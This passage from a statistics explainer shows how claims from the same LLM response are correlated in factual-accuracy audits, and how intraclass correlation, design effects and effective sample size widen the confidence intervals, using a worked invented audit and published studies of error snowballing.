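# Clustered errors in LLM accuracy audits: sampling, intervals and tests when several facts come from one query

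## What an accuracy audit measures and what standard tests assume

An accuracy audit of a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) estimates how often the factual claims in its answers are true. An auditor collects a sample of answers, checks each claim in them, and reports the percentage that are correct. Developers publish these percentages for their models, and researchers use them to compare training methods.

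Because the percentage comes from a sample, it needs a margin of error, and the textbook formula for that margin assumes the checked statements are independent. One long answer can contain dozens of statements, which tend to be right or wrong together, so 200 statements from 20 answers provide less information about the model than 200 statements from 200 answers. The textbook margin is then too narrow, and noise can be mistaken for a finding. Other sciences have long known how to handle this problem, but Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the literature on evaluating language models had largely ignored what those sciences know about analysing experiments.

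A query is one question or instruction that the auditor gives the model, and the response is the text the model generates. A claim is one checkable factual statement that the auditor takes from a response and marks correct or incorrect. A cluster is a group of claims that enter the sample together, which here usually means all the checked claims from one query.

### From queries to a percentage

The auditor first chooses queries, which can come from a log of real use, a published benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), or the auditor's own writing. The model then generates a response to each query. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so running the same query again can produce a different text with different mistakes.

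The next step is to turn each response into a list of claims and check them. Doing this by hand is slow, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) automates it. An LLM goes through the response sentence by sentence, with up to three sentences before and one after as context, and extracts each verifiable claim, replacing pronouns with names so that the claim makes sense alone. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever time, place or other detail a checker needs to identify it. The extractor skips advice, opinion and fiction. *VERISCORE* then searches Google for each claim, and another LLM compares the claim with up to ten results and marks it supported or unsupported. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses the same extraction procedure and defines factual precision as the fraction of claims that are supported, which is the percentage an accuracy audit reports.

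A claim can be "unsupported" without being false. Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims against search results, and found that 55% were supported, under 3% were contradicted and the remaining 42% were inconclusive. They grouped the inconclusive claims with the contradicted ones, so most of the "errors" in such an audit are claims for which the search turned up no good evidence either way.

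An accuracy score can depend heavily on how the claims are checked. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applied five published training methods to one base model and scored the results with VeriScore. Two of its authors also labelled 300 claims themselves. Where their labels agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Replacing web search with the Wikipedia article on each person lowered the base model's score on biographies from 35% to 14%.

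Formulas for sampling error do not correct for a biased checker. A margin of error describes how far the accuracy figure might move if the same checker marked claims from other queries. A larger sample narrows that margin but does not remove the bias.

### Extraction decides how many claims there are

Unlike the people interviewed in a survey, claims are not countable units until an extractor writes them down.

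Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four claim extractors on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore produced 7,475 claims, their own Claimify 12,533, SAFE 24,185 and DnD 29,036, a range of about 19 to 73 claims per answer. Part of the gap comes from which sentences each extractor treats as containing a claim. VeriScore found a claim in 40% of sentences and SAFE in 99%. The rest comes from how finely each extractor splits a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, one per state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract that at least one state has such a ban, or that California exists. They see no clear endpoint to the splitting.

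Splitting a response into very small claims also produces claims that overlap. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If Longwood House were not a museum, a single mistake would count three times.

The number of claims can vary even when an audit uses a single extractor. Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring procedure twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The count also depends partly on the auditor's budget. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers rather than from model answers, used a small, cheap model although two stronger ones scored better. The cheap model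 fell short mostly in recall, meaning that it missed claims the stronger ones would have listed. It may still be a sensible choice at high volume.

### A naive interval for one audit

Take an invented audit. The auditor draws 20 queries at random from a large log of user queries, generates one response to each, and checks 10 claims per response. The errors fall like this:

| Wrong claims in the response | Number of responses | Wrong claims in total |
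|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 20 | 30 |

So 170 of the 200 claims are correct, and the auditor reports 85%.

The audit's 85% may differ from the true accuracy, which is what an audit of the entire log would find. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, each time with 20 fresh queries from the log, the percentages would scatter around the true accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter (formally, the standard deviation of the estimate over repetitions). In practice the auditor has only one sample, and has to use a formula to estimate the standard error from it.

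A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent observations roughly follow, because 95% of the area under the curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. Over many repeated audits, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value, and the share that actually do is the procedure's coverage. Coverage falls when the standard error is underestimated. If the formula gives half of the real standard error, a nominal 95% interval extends only 0.98 real standard errors each way, and its coverage is about 67%.

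For scores that are either 0 or 1, Miller gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of observations. With p = 0.85 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 80.1% to 89.9%. Many statistics packages use a multiplier from the t-distribution to account for estimating the standard error from the same data. With 200 observations that multiplier is 1.97, so the interval barely changes.

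This is the naive interval. Standard software will produce it, or something very close to it, without a warning if an auditor enters the data as 200 rows of zeros and ones.

### Where independence enters

Two claims are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. The formula above requires every pair of claims to be independent.

Score each claim 1 if correct and 0 if not, and call the scores X₁ to X₂₀₀. Accuracy is their sum divided by 200, so its standard error depends on the variance of the sum (variance is the square of the standard deviation). For any set of quantities, independent or not:

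Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j

The covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to be high together and low together, and zero if they are independent. The naive formula includes the variances but omits all the covariances.

Standard tests assume zero covariance between every pair of claims. An audit of 200 claims, with 10 from each of 20 responses, has 19,900 pairs. In 19,000 of these, the two claims come from different queries, and zero covariance is a reasonable assumption because the auditor drew the queries at random. The other 900 pairs, 45 per response, are claims from the same response, and random selection of queries doesn't justify the assumption for them.

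A claim that is correct with probability 0.85 has variance 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The sum of two such claims has variance 0.255 if they are independent. If they are always right or wrong together, their covariance is also 0.1275, and the variance of the sum doubles to 0.51. With ten claims that are always right or wrong together, the variance is ten times what the naive formula gives. An audit made up only of such responses would effectively have 20 observations, with a standard error of √(0.1275/20), or 8.0 points instead of 2.5. Real audits usually fall between these extremes. Miller describes the corrected standard error, which adds the within-cluster terms back in, as a kind of sliding scale between them.

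The invented audit is not at the independent end of the scale. If each claim had a 15% chance of being wrong regardless of its neighbours, about 20% of responses with ten claims would have no errors. That would be about four of the 20 responses, but ten are free of errors. Only about nine responses in a million would have eight or more errors. Something is producing errors in batches, which could happen if, for instance, the model describes a namesake of the person in the query.

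The naive standard error also depends on which extractor the auditor uses. VeriScore extracts 7,475 claims from the 396 Copilot answers, while DnD extracts 29,036. If 85% of claims were correct with either extractor, the naive standard error would be 0.41 points with VeriScore and 0.21 points with DnD. Switching to DnD would halve the margin of error without asking the model any more questions, so the naive formula cannot be measuring how much the auditor knows about the model.

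### Every claim equal, or every response equal

Even with the right margin of error, "85% accurate" is ambiguous. It could mean claim-weighted accuracy, which is the number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims, so responses with more claims count for more. Or it could mean response-weighted accuracy, which is the average of the responses' individual accuracies, so every response counts the same.

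Suppose a model gives four short responses with 5 claims each, all correct, and one long response with 30 claims, of which 15 are wrong. Claim-weighted accuracy is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Response-weighted accuracy is the average of four scores of 100% and one of 50%, which is 90%. Both figures are valid. The first is the chance that a claim picked at random from all 50 is true, and the second is the chance if a response is picked at random first and then a claim within it.

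In the invented audit, response-weighted and claim-weighted accuracy are equal because every response contributes ten claims. If the responses instead contained anywhere from 10 to 60 claims and the auditor picked ten at random from each, the 85% would estimate response-weighted accuracy. To estimate claim-weighted accuracy, the auditor would have to weight each response by the number of claims it contains. That number varies even for short questions. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports between 1 and 8 claims per response on one set of questions and between 2 and 10 on another.

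Weighting by claim instead of by response can change published results by more than the effects under study. In the experiments by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained base model's average biography response had 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported, so its claim-weighted precision is about 43%. The precision they report, which averages over responses, is 35%. FLAME, one of the five training methods, scores slightly below the base model by their measure, at 34%, but slightly above it when weighted by claim, at 45%. The two measures therefore rank the models in opposite order, although the differences are small and the response-weighted one is not statistically significant.

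Response-weighting needs a rule for scoring responses that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues score them as zero. One of their trained models, FAITH, answered general factual instructions so briefly that it averaged about 0.1 claims per response, and its precision was 10%. Excluding the empty responses raises that figure to 78%. Claim-weighting needs no such rule because an empty response adds nothing to either count, but it ignores the fact that the model mostly failed to answer.

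Another per-response figure is the share of responses with at least one serious error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering four of the company's earlier models, gives both this figure and the share of claims that were incorrect. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so it did slightly worse than o3 by claim but slightly better by response. In the invented audit, 15% of claims are wrong and half of the responses contain an error.

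The choice between claim-weighting and response-weighting depends on how people use the output. If they pull single facts out of a large body of generated text, claim-weighting fits. If they read one response and act on it, response-weighting fits better. It also keeps a long response from counting more in the total because the extractor split it into a hundred fragments. Either way, auditors should state which weighting they used.

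### These queries, or queries like them

It is also unclear whether the 85% describes the model on these 20 queries or on the whole log they came from.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-3. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The best estimate can be the same for both, but the margins of error differ. The publication recommends generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy.

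The standard error is the scatter of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the audit, so it depends on what changes from one repetition to the next. If the target is accuracy on these 20 queries, each repetition gives the model the same 20, and only its responses vary. A hard query lowers the average equally in every repetition, so it adds no scatter. If the target is accuracy on the whole log, each repetition draws 20 new queries, and the sampling error also includes the variation in how many hard ones are drawn. The randomness of generation counts in both cases, because the model generates new responses in every repetition.

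Miller puts this into a formula for the simple case of one score per question. Write the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and ε is the luck of the particular attempt. Then the variance of the average over n questions is

(Var(x) + average variance of ε)/n

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts of the variance data noise and prediction noise. For a fixed set of questions, only the prediction noise remains. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average variance of ε is 1/6, so a third of the total variance comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who cares only about the questions in the test can drop that third, which reduces the standard error by about 18%.

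NIST's *New Report*, a web page summarising AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but whether it would be better on another set is unknown.

The fixed set is the right target when the model will only face questions from that set. Wang's example is a driving theory test for which the authorities publish all the questions. Another would be a company chatbot that answers the same 20 frequently asked questions all day. Such cases are rare. People mostly read an accuracy figure as a forecast of how the model will do on new queries, and for that they need the wider interval.

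The wider target needs a population to generalise to, and that population depends on where the queries came from. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. If the auditor draws queries at random from a log, the log is the population and the assumption is true by construction. If the auditor wrote the 20 queries, the population is something like "queries this auditor might have written", and no interval calculated from them can be extended to what customers ask.

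Even if an auditor treats the queries as fixed, the naive interval can be too wide or too narrow, because it has two opposing errors that may not cancel. Fixing the queries removes the variation between them, which the naive formula partly includes, and this tends to make the interval too wide. But the ten claims in a response still come from a single run of the model, and if that run goes wrong early, several of the claims will be wrong together. This tends to make the interval too narrow.

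The invented audit has only one response per query, so it cannot show whether the response with eight errors came from a query that the model gets wrong every time or was one bad draw on a query that it usually handles well. The auditor does not need to know which to estimate accuracy over the whole log, because the spread among the 20 responses already includes variation between queries and variation between responses to the same query. The distinction matters a great deal for accuracy on these 20 queries alone, and finding out requires putting each query to the model at least twice.

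## Why claims from the same query are right or wrong together

In the invented audit, 15% of all claims are wrong. When a randomly chosen claim is wrong, another claim picked at random from the same response is wrong 43% of the time. When the first claim is correct, the figure is 10%. Several things can cause this correlation, some while the model writes and others when the auditor's tools split the text into claims and check them.

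### How one problem becomes several wrong claims

The simplest cause is how much the model's training data contained about the subject. A model asked about a minor nineteenth-century botanist may get the birthplace, the university and the dates of every expedition wrong because it was trained on almost nothing about the botanist. The same model will get nearly everything right about Marie Curie. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) chose its test subjects from a collection of things that real chatbot users had asked about. Models got close to 100% of claims wrong at one extreme of the collection and close to 0% at the other. The study left out both extremes because it was about how errors develop over the course of a response.

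A model that searches the web before answering can also get several claims wrong because of one bad source. Suppose it takes a company's chief executive, headcount and head office from a profile that is four years out of date. All three claims may be wrong, even though they look unrelated and the model copied each one correctly.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied six deep research agents, which are systems that plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report. The agents used much more of what they retrieved early than of what they retrieved later. They also favoured material that many retrieved passages repeated. When the researchers grouped similar passages and examined the most relevant quarter of the groups, they found that the agents had ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A long report can therefore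 rely on a few early or much-repeated pages, and a mistake in one of them can lead to errors in many claims.

An early error can also lead to later ones, because a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and each choice depends on the text so far. If the model wrongly writes in the second sentence of a biography that a novelist moved to Canada in 1970, it may then invent a Toronto publisher and a Canadian literary prize because they fit the story. Muru Zhang and colleagues named this "hallucination snowballing" in 2024.

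When claims overlap, like the four that SAFE made from one remark about Longwood House, an audit counts one mistake by the model as several.

The checker can also be wrong about many claims in the same response. FActScore, an early automatic checker, compares every claim in a biography with a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that mentions who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore marks it unsupported because the director is named on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. When someone's page is short, many true claims about them will fail for the same reason. FActScore agreed with the human majority on only 70% of 786 claims that three people had also checked.

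*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) documents a bigger failure. It used 13 questions to compare two ways of supplying a model with research papers. By mistake, the checker saw only part of the evidence for 128 of the first system's 132 cited claims, but all of the evidence for the second system's claims. It initially found support for 19% of the first system's cited claims, against 40% for the second. With the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed and the first system came out ahead.

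That fault affected nearly every response from one system, so it biased the comparison instead of creating clusters. Thin Wikipedia pages affect only some responses, so they do create clusters. Running the same checker again does little to fix either problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times. On its main test set, the ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because the models mostly repeated their own mistakes.

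### Differences between responses and links between neighbours

Poor knowledge, a bad source and a faulty check can lower the accuracy of an entire response. Split sentences, and early errors that lead to later ones, mostly link claims that are close together in the text. Statistically these are different patterns, and the covariance from the previous section separates into a part for each. For two claims j and k from the same response:

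Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Var(a) + average of Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ within a response)

Here a is the response's underlying accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for all its claims. Var(a) measures how much accuracy differs between responses, and it adds the same amount to the covariance of every pair of claims in a response, however far apart they are. The last term measures any covariance that remains between two claims once the response's accuracy is known. If an error makes only the next claim or two more likely to be wrong, this term is positive for neighbouring claims and close to zero for distant ones.

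The variance of the number of correct claims depends heavily on how many pairs of claims are correlated. If a response has ten claims and only adjacent claims are correlated, at 0.1, there are nine correlated pairs and the variance is 18% higher than it would be with independent claims. If all 45 pairs have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 90% higher. The intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between the correctness of two claims from the same response, covers all 45 pairs, so a study of adjacent claims alone can easily miss most of the correlation that increases the variance.

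### Do errors spread through a biography?

Zhao and colleagues studied why longer responses are less accurate by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varying only the requested length. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then searched Google for the claims that Wikipedia did not support. This procedure agreed with human checkers on 89% of claims. Accuracy fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

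One possible explanation was that errors propagate. To test it, Zhao and colleagues lined up the claims of each biography in order, scored unsupported claims 1 and supported claims 0, and calculated the autocorrelation:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the score of claim t, x̄ is the average score in that biography, and the lag k is the distance between the two claims. Averaged over all biographies, the coefficient was about 0.1 at lag 1 and near zero at every longer lag. The lag-1 coefficient was also about 0.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it was 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

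They also planted errors by altering a fact in the first sentence of each biography (in their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth) and having GPT-4o continue from the altered sentence. The original first sentences were 97.08% correct and the altered ones 82.95%. After an altered opening, accuracy was slightly lower in the second sentence (91.50% against 92.01%), but the planted errors did not lower accuracy over all the sentences after the first (91.17% against 90.79%).

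This is good evidence against one kind of snowballing, though the test was fairly gentle. Most facts in the altered sentences were still correct, and a model can infer little else from a wrong birthday. Telling it that Ford was a Canadian surgeon would have been a harder test.

A second explanation was that models have trouble continuing a long text accurately, whatever it is about. Zhao and colleagues had the model write about a person's early life and then, in a separate section of fixed length, about their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered accuracy in the career section only from 92.50% to 92.26%.

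The remaining explanation, and the one they favour, is facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and adds less reliable details when it has to keep going. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a life with 400 words split equally between two parts, balancing the topics so that both conditions covered the same ground. The split versions were 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points more accurate. For early life and career, accuracy was 88.27% in the split version and 86.02% in the unsplit one.

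The weak autocorrelation does not show that claims are close to independent. The formula subtracts each response's own average, x̄, before comparing neighbours, which removes the differences between responses, where most of the dependence may be. It measures whether a response's errors are next to each other, but not whether some responses have many more errors than others.

The autocorrelation is the wrong statistic for judging whether ρ is small. In the invented audit, one response has eight errors and four have one each. If the errors fall in random order within each response, the expected coefficient at lag 1 is the same for all five, so it doesn't reflect the 43% and 10% from the start of this section. With ten claims, this expected value is −0.1 rather than zero because deviations from a response's own average must sum to zero. In biographies with 60 claims, the shift is under 0.02.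 The ten responses with no errors would drop out because the formula gives zero divided by zero for them.

Even the correlation of 0.1 at lag 1 may not reflect propagation. Adjacent claims often come from the same sentence, so splitting sentences into overlapping claims would produce a correlation at short lags and none at longer ones, which is the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

### Snowballing in small models

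Chakrabarti (July 2026) did not remove differences between responses from the main count. Four open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters answered the LongFact++ prompts, which cover 401 topics. Claude extracted the claims and checked them with web searches. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was unsupported immediately after an unsupported claim and immediately after a supported one. The relative risk R is the first rate divided by the second.

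Some topics are harder than others, so the study repeats the count using only mixed responses, those with at least one supported and one unsupported claim. Each row below is based on 2,400 to 8,100 pairs of consecutive claims. The last column, which is not from the study, is the difference between the two rates. This difference equals the correlation between neighbouring claims if the first and second claims in the pairs have the same overall error rate.

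| Responses | Parameters (billions) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk R | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| All | 1.7 | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| All | 4 | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| All | 8 | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Mixed | 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 0.20 |
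| Mixed | 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 0.21 |

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball mistakes faster holds for relative risk (R), but the correlation hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. R has a ceiling that depends on the error rate. If 74% of claims that follow a supported claim are unsupported, R cannot exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, and the smallest model is already close to that at 1.28. The ceiling rises as models improve, so R has more room to grow.

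These models also make far more errors than the one in the invented audit. To carry a relative risk over to another error rate p, write q for the error rate after a correct claim, so that the rate after a wrong claim is Rq. The overall rate is then p = pRq + (1 − p)q, which gives q = p/(1 + p(R − 1)). The correlation is the difference between the two rates, Rq − q:

correlation between neighbours = p(R − 1)/(1 + p(R − 1))

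At an error rate of p = 0.15, the relative risks (R) of 1.28 to 2.85 for all responses correspond to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.22, and the mixed range of 1.08 to 1.71 corresponds to about 0.01 to 0.10. With R = 2.85, a claim would be wrong 12% of the time after a correct claim and 33% of the time after a wrong one. These figures assume that R stays the same when the error rate changes, which there is no strong reason to expect. If the correlation stayed the same instead, it would be 0.21 to 0.42 for all responses.

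Looking only at mixed responses, which leaves out those that are entirely right or entirely wrong, doesn't fully control for topic either, because the rest can still differ a lot in how many errors they contain. All ten responses with errors in the invented audit are mixed, and they have between one and eight errors each. Shuffling the claims within each response removes any snowballing, where one error leads to the next, but a claim is still wrong 43% of the time after a wrong claim and 24% after a correct one. The relative risk is 1.76, higher than any in the mixed rows of the table.

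An experiment in the same study gives better evidence that one error leads to another. After the model made an unsupported claim, Chakrabarti made it less likely to choose words whose probabilities differed by an unusual amount from those given by a larger model in the same family. Doing this only in the gap before the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Chakrabarti held the average disagreement between the two models fixed so that the smaller one would not just copy the larger. But the larger model's probabilities still influenced the choice of words, so its knowledge may account for some of the improvement.

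The two studies' results for neighbouring claims are closer than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.1 to 0.18, and those in the mixed rows above range from 0.06 to 0.21. Randomness in word choice doesn't explain the disagreement about causes. Zhao and colleagues always had the model pick the most likely next word, and when Chakrabarti did the same on 32 prompts, the relative risk in mixed responses was still between 1.43 and 2.14.

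### Later claims are worse

Both studies found that accuracy declines as a response goes on. GPT-4o's biographies were 97% correct in the first sentence and 92% in the second. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the error rate by position on LongFact++. Over a typical response, the share of unsupported claims rose from 21% to 42% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 11% to 28% for the version with 32 billion. The larger model makes fewer errors at both the start and the end, so most people would call it more reliable. Chakrabarti claims that bigger models are less reliable because the larger model's error rate rises more in relative terms.

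Accuracy declines over the course of a long response, so an auditor who checks only the first ten claims of each will overestimate it. The decline makes neighbouring claims only slightly more alike, since a steady rise in the error rate from 21% to 42% produces a correlation of less than 0.02 between them. If response lengths vary, it can also add to the differences between responses, because long ones contain more of the less accurate late claims.

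### Research agents

A research agent can carry an error from one search to the next. If it wrongly concludes that a company was founded in 2015, it may spend the next steps looking for investors from that year. Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens on 100 queries they had chosen as likely to cause errors. For the five agents whose plans they could see, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier false claim.

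That is rare, but the rate is per planned step, not per claim, so it can't be compared with the figures for biographies. One misguided search might supply a whole section of a report. Zhan and colleagues also linked false claims to earlier false claims that implied them. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors at the start of such chains occurred in the first third of the process. Some of the links may not be causal, since this method could also link two false claims taken from the same bad page, or one claim stated twice.

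### How large is ρ for claims in one response?

A search found no published estimate of ρ for claims within a response. The closest estimate comes from the statistical model that Chakrabarti used to study position. It gives each response its own baseline on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is supported) and estimates how widely the baselines vary. Across eleven open models, the standard deviation τ of the baselines ranges from 1.09 to 1.67 on LongFact++ and from 1.04 to 3.01 on biographies.

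A standard formula turns τ into a correlation:

correlation on the log-odds scale = τ²/(τ² + π²/3)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to comments about the same scientific paper and got 0.25 to 0.29. Chakrabarti's values give 0.27 to 0.46 on LongFact++ and 0.25 to 0.73 on biographies.

These figures are too high for an audit because they describe an underlying continuous score, and the correlation between right-or-wrong marks is lower. For a given τ, that correlation is the variance in accuracy between responses divided by p(1 − p), where p is average accuracy. If p is 85%, the median τ on LongFact++ (1.26) gives a ρ of about 0.17, and the median on biographies (1.99) gives about 0.32. The invented audit's ρ is at the upper end of that range.

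Both numbers are rough because they come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the biographies covered only 64 people, with fewer than nine claims per response on average for the Qwen3 models. The value of τ also includes Claude's mistakes as the checker. This matters little for planning an audit, since an automatic checker will also make shared mistakes.

Correlations between whole responses to the same prompt are of similar size, 0.258 in *Who Gets Named* (2026) and 0.171 in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), but neither paper measured factual accuracy claim by claim.

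Existing data might provide a direct estimate of ρ. Zhao and colleagues released their code and data, and if the verdicts are still grouped by biography, calculating ρ for GPT-4o would take a few minutes. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, also released labelled claims from long answers, but they had removed claims that did not make sense alone, so the rest may not be typical. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand but took at most one from each response, so those claims cannot be used to estimate ρ. An auditor who records which response each claim came from can estimate ρ from the audit itself.

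## Measuring the loss: intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Given ρ, an auditor can calculate how many independent claims would give the same precision as the sample. The method comes from survey research, where interviewers visit many households in each of a few villages to limit travel costs. Households in the same village resemble each other somewhat, as claims in the same response do, so survey statisticians needed to know how much precision they lost by sampling this way.

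### From covariances to the design effect

Suppose an audit has G responses with m checked claims each. Every claim has the same variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong marks. Two claims have correlation ρ if they come from the same response and zero otherwise.

The variance of the total number of correct claims is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The Gm variances add up to Gmσ². Each claim also has m − 1 companions in its response and a covariance of ρσ² with each of them, which adds Gm(m − 1)ρσ². So

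Var(total) = Gmσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Accuracy is this total divided by Gm, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by (Gm)²:

Var(accuracy) = σ²/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the naive variance, and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance under independent sampling of the same number of units. Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. The effective sample size is the number of claims divided by the design effect, and the corrected standard error is the naive standard error multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

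The formula holds without assuming a normal distribution or explaining why claims go wrong together. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derived a more general version from the same assumptions about variances and correlations. If some pairs of claims within a response are more strongly correlated than others, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in the response. In the previous section's example of ten claims with only neighbours correlated, ρ is 0.02 and the design effect is 1.18.

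### What different values of ρ mean

If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the naive formula is correct. If ρ is 1, the claims in a response are always all right or all wrong, so the design effect is m. In that case, 200 claims from 20 responses have an effective sample size of 20.

A negative ρ means that errors fall more evenly across responses than they would by chance. If every query in a log asked for nine easy facts and one obscure one, and the model always got only the obscure one wrong, every sample of responses would show exactly 90% accuracy. The design effect would then be zero and ρ would be −1/9, the lowest value possible with ten claims per response. At ρ = −0.02, the design effect is 0.82, and 200 claims give as much precision as 244 independent ones. Kalton and colleagues consider truly negative values unlikely in practice, although estimates from samples are often negative.

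Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers test prompts that developers write from a limited number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test whose 14 subjects average about 859 questions each, and estimated ρ for the difference between two models' scores. The median ρ was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was above 30.

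### Estimating ρ step by step

The standard estimate comes from one-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the marks into a part between responses and a part within them. The formulas below follow Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*. For each response, the auditor computes two quantities, where pᵢ is the response's own accuracy and p is the overall accuracy:

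- between responses: m(pᵢ − p)²
- within the response: m pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

In the invented audit, m is 10 and p is 0.85:

| Wrong claims | Responses | Accuracy of each | Between, all such responses | Within, all such responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 2.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 90% | 0.100 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.050 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 70% | 0.225 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 1.225 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 40% | 2.025 | 2.4 |
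| 8 | 1 | 20% | 4.225 | 1.6 |
| Sum of squares | 20 | | 10.100 | 15.4 |

Each sum of squares is then divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values free to vary once the averages are fixed. There are G − 1 = 19 between responses and G(m − 1) = 180 within them:

- between-response mean square: B = 10.1/19 = 0.532
- within-response mean square: W = 15.4/180 = 0.0856

If the claims were independent, both mean squares would estimate the variance of a single claim and would come out at about the same size. Here B is six times W. On average, B exceeds W by m times the variance in accuracy between responses, so the estimate of ρ is

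ρ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W) = (0.532 − 0.0856)/(0.532 + 9 × 0.0856) = 0.34

The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.34, or about 4.1, and the effective sample size is 200/4.1, or about 49. The standard error is therefore about 5.1 percentage points instead of 2.5, and the naive interval is half as wide as it should be.

The previous section began with error rates of 43% and 10%. Their difference, 0.33, is also an estimate of ρ, so it provides a check on the estimate of 0.34. The difference is slightly smaller because it doesn't correct for estimating the overall accuracy from the same 20 responses.

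### Twenty queries have a ceiling

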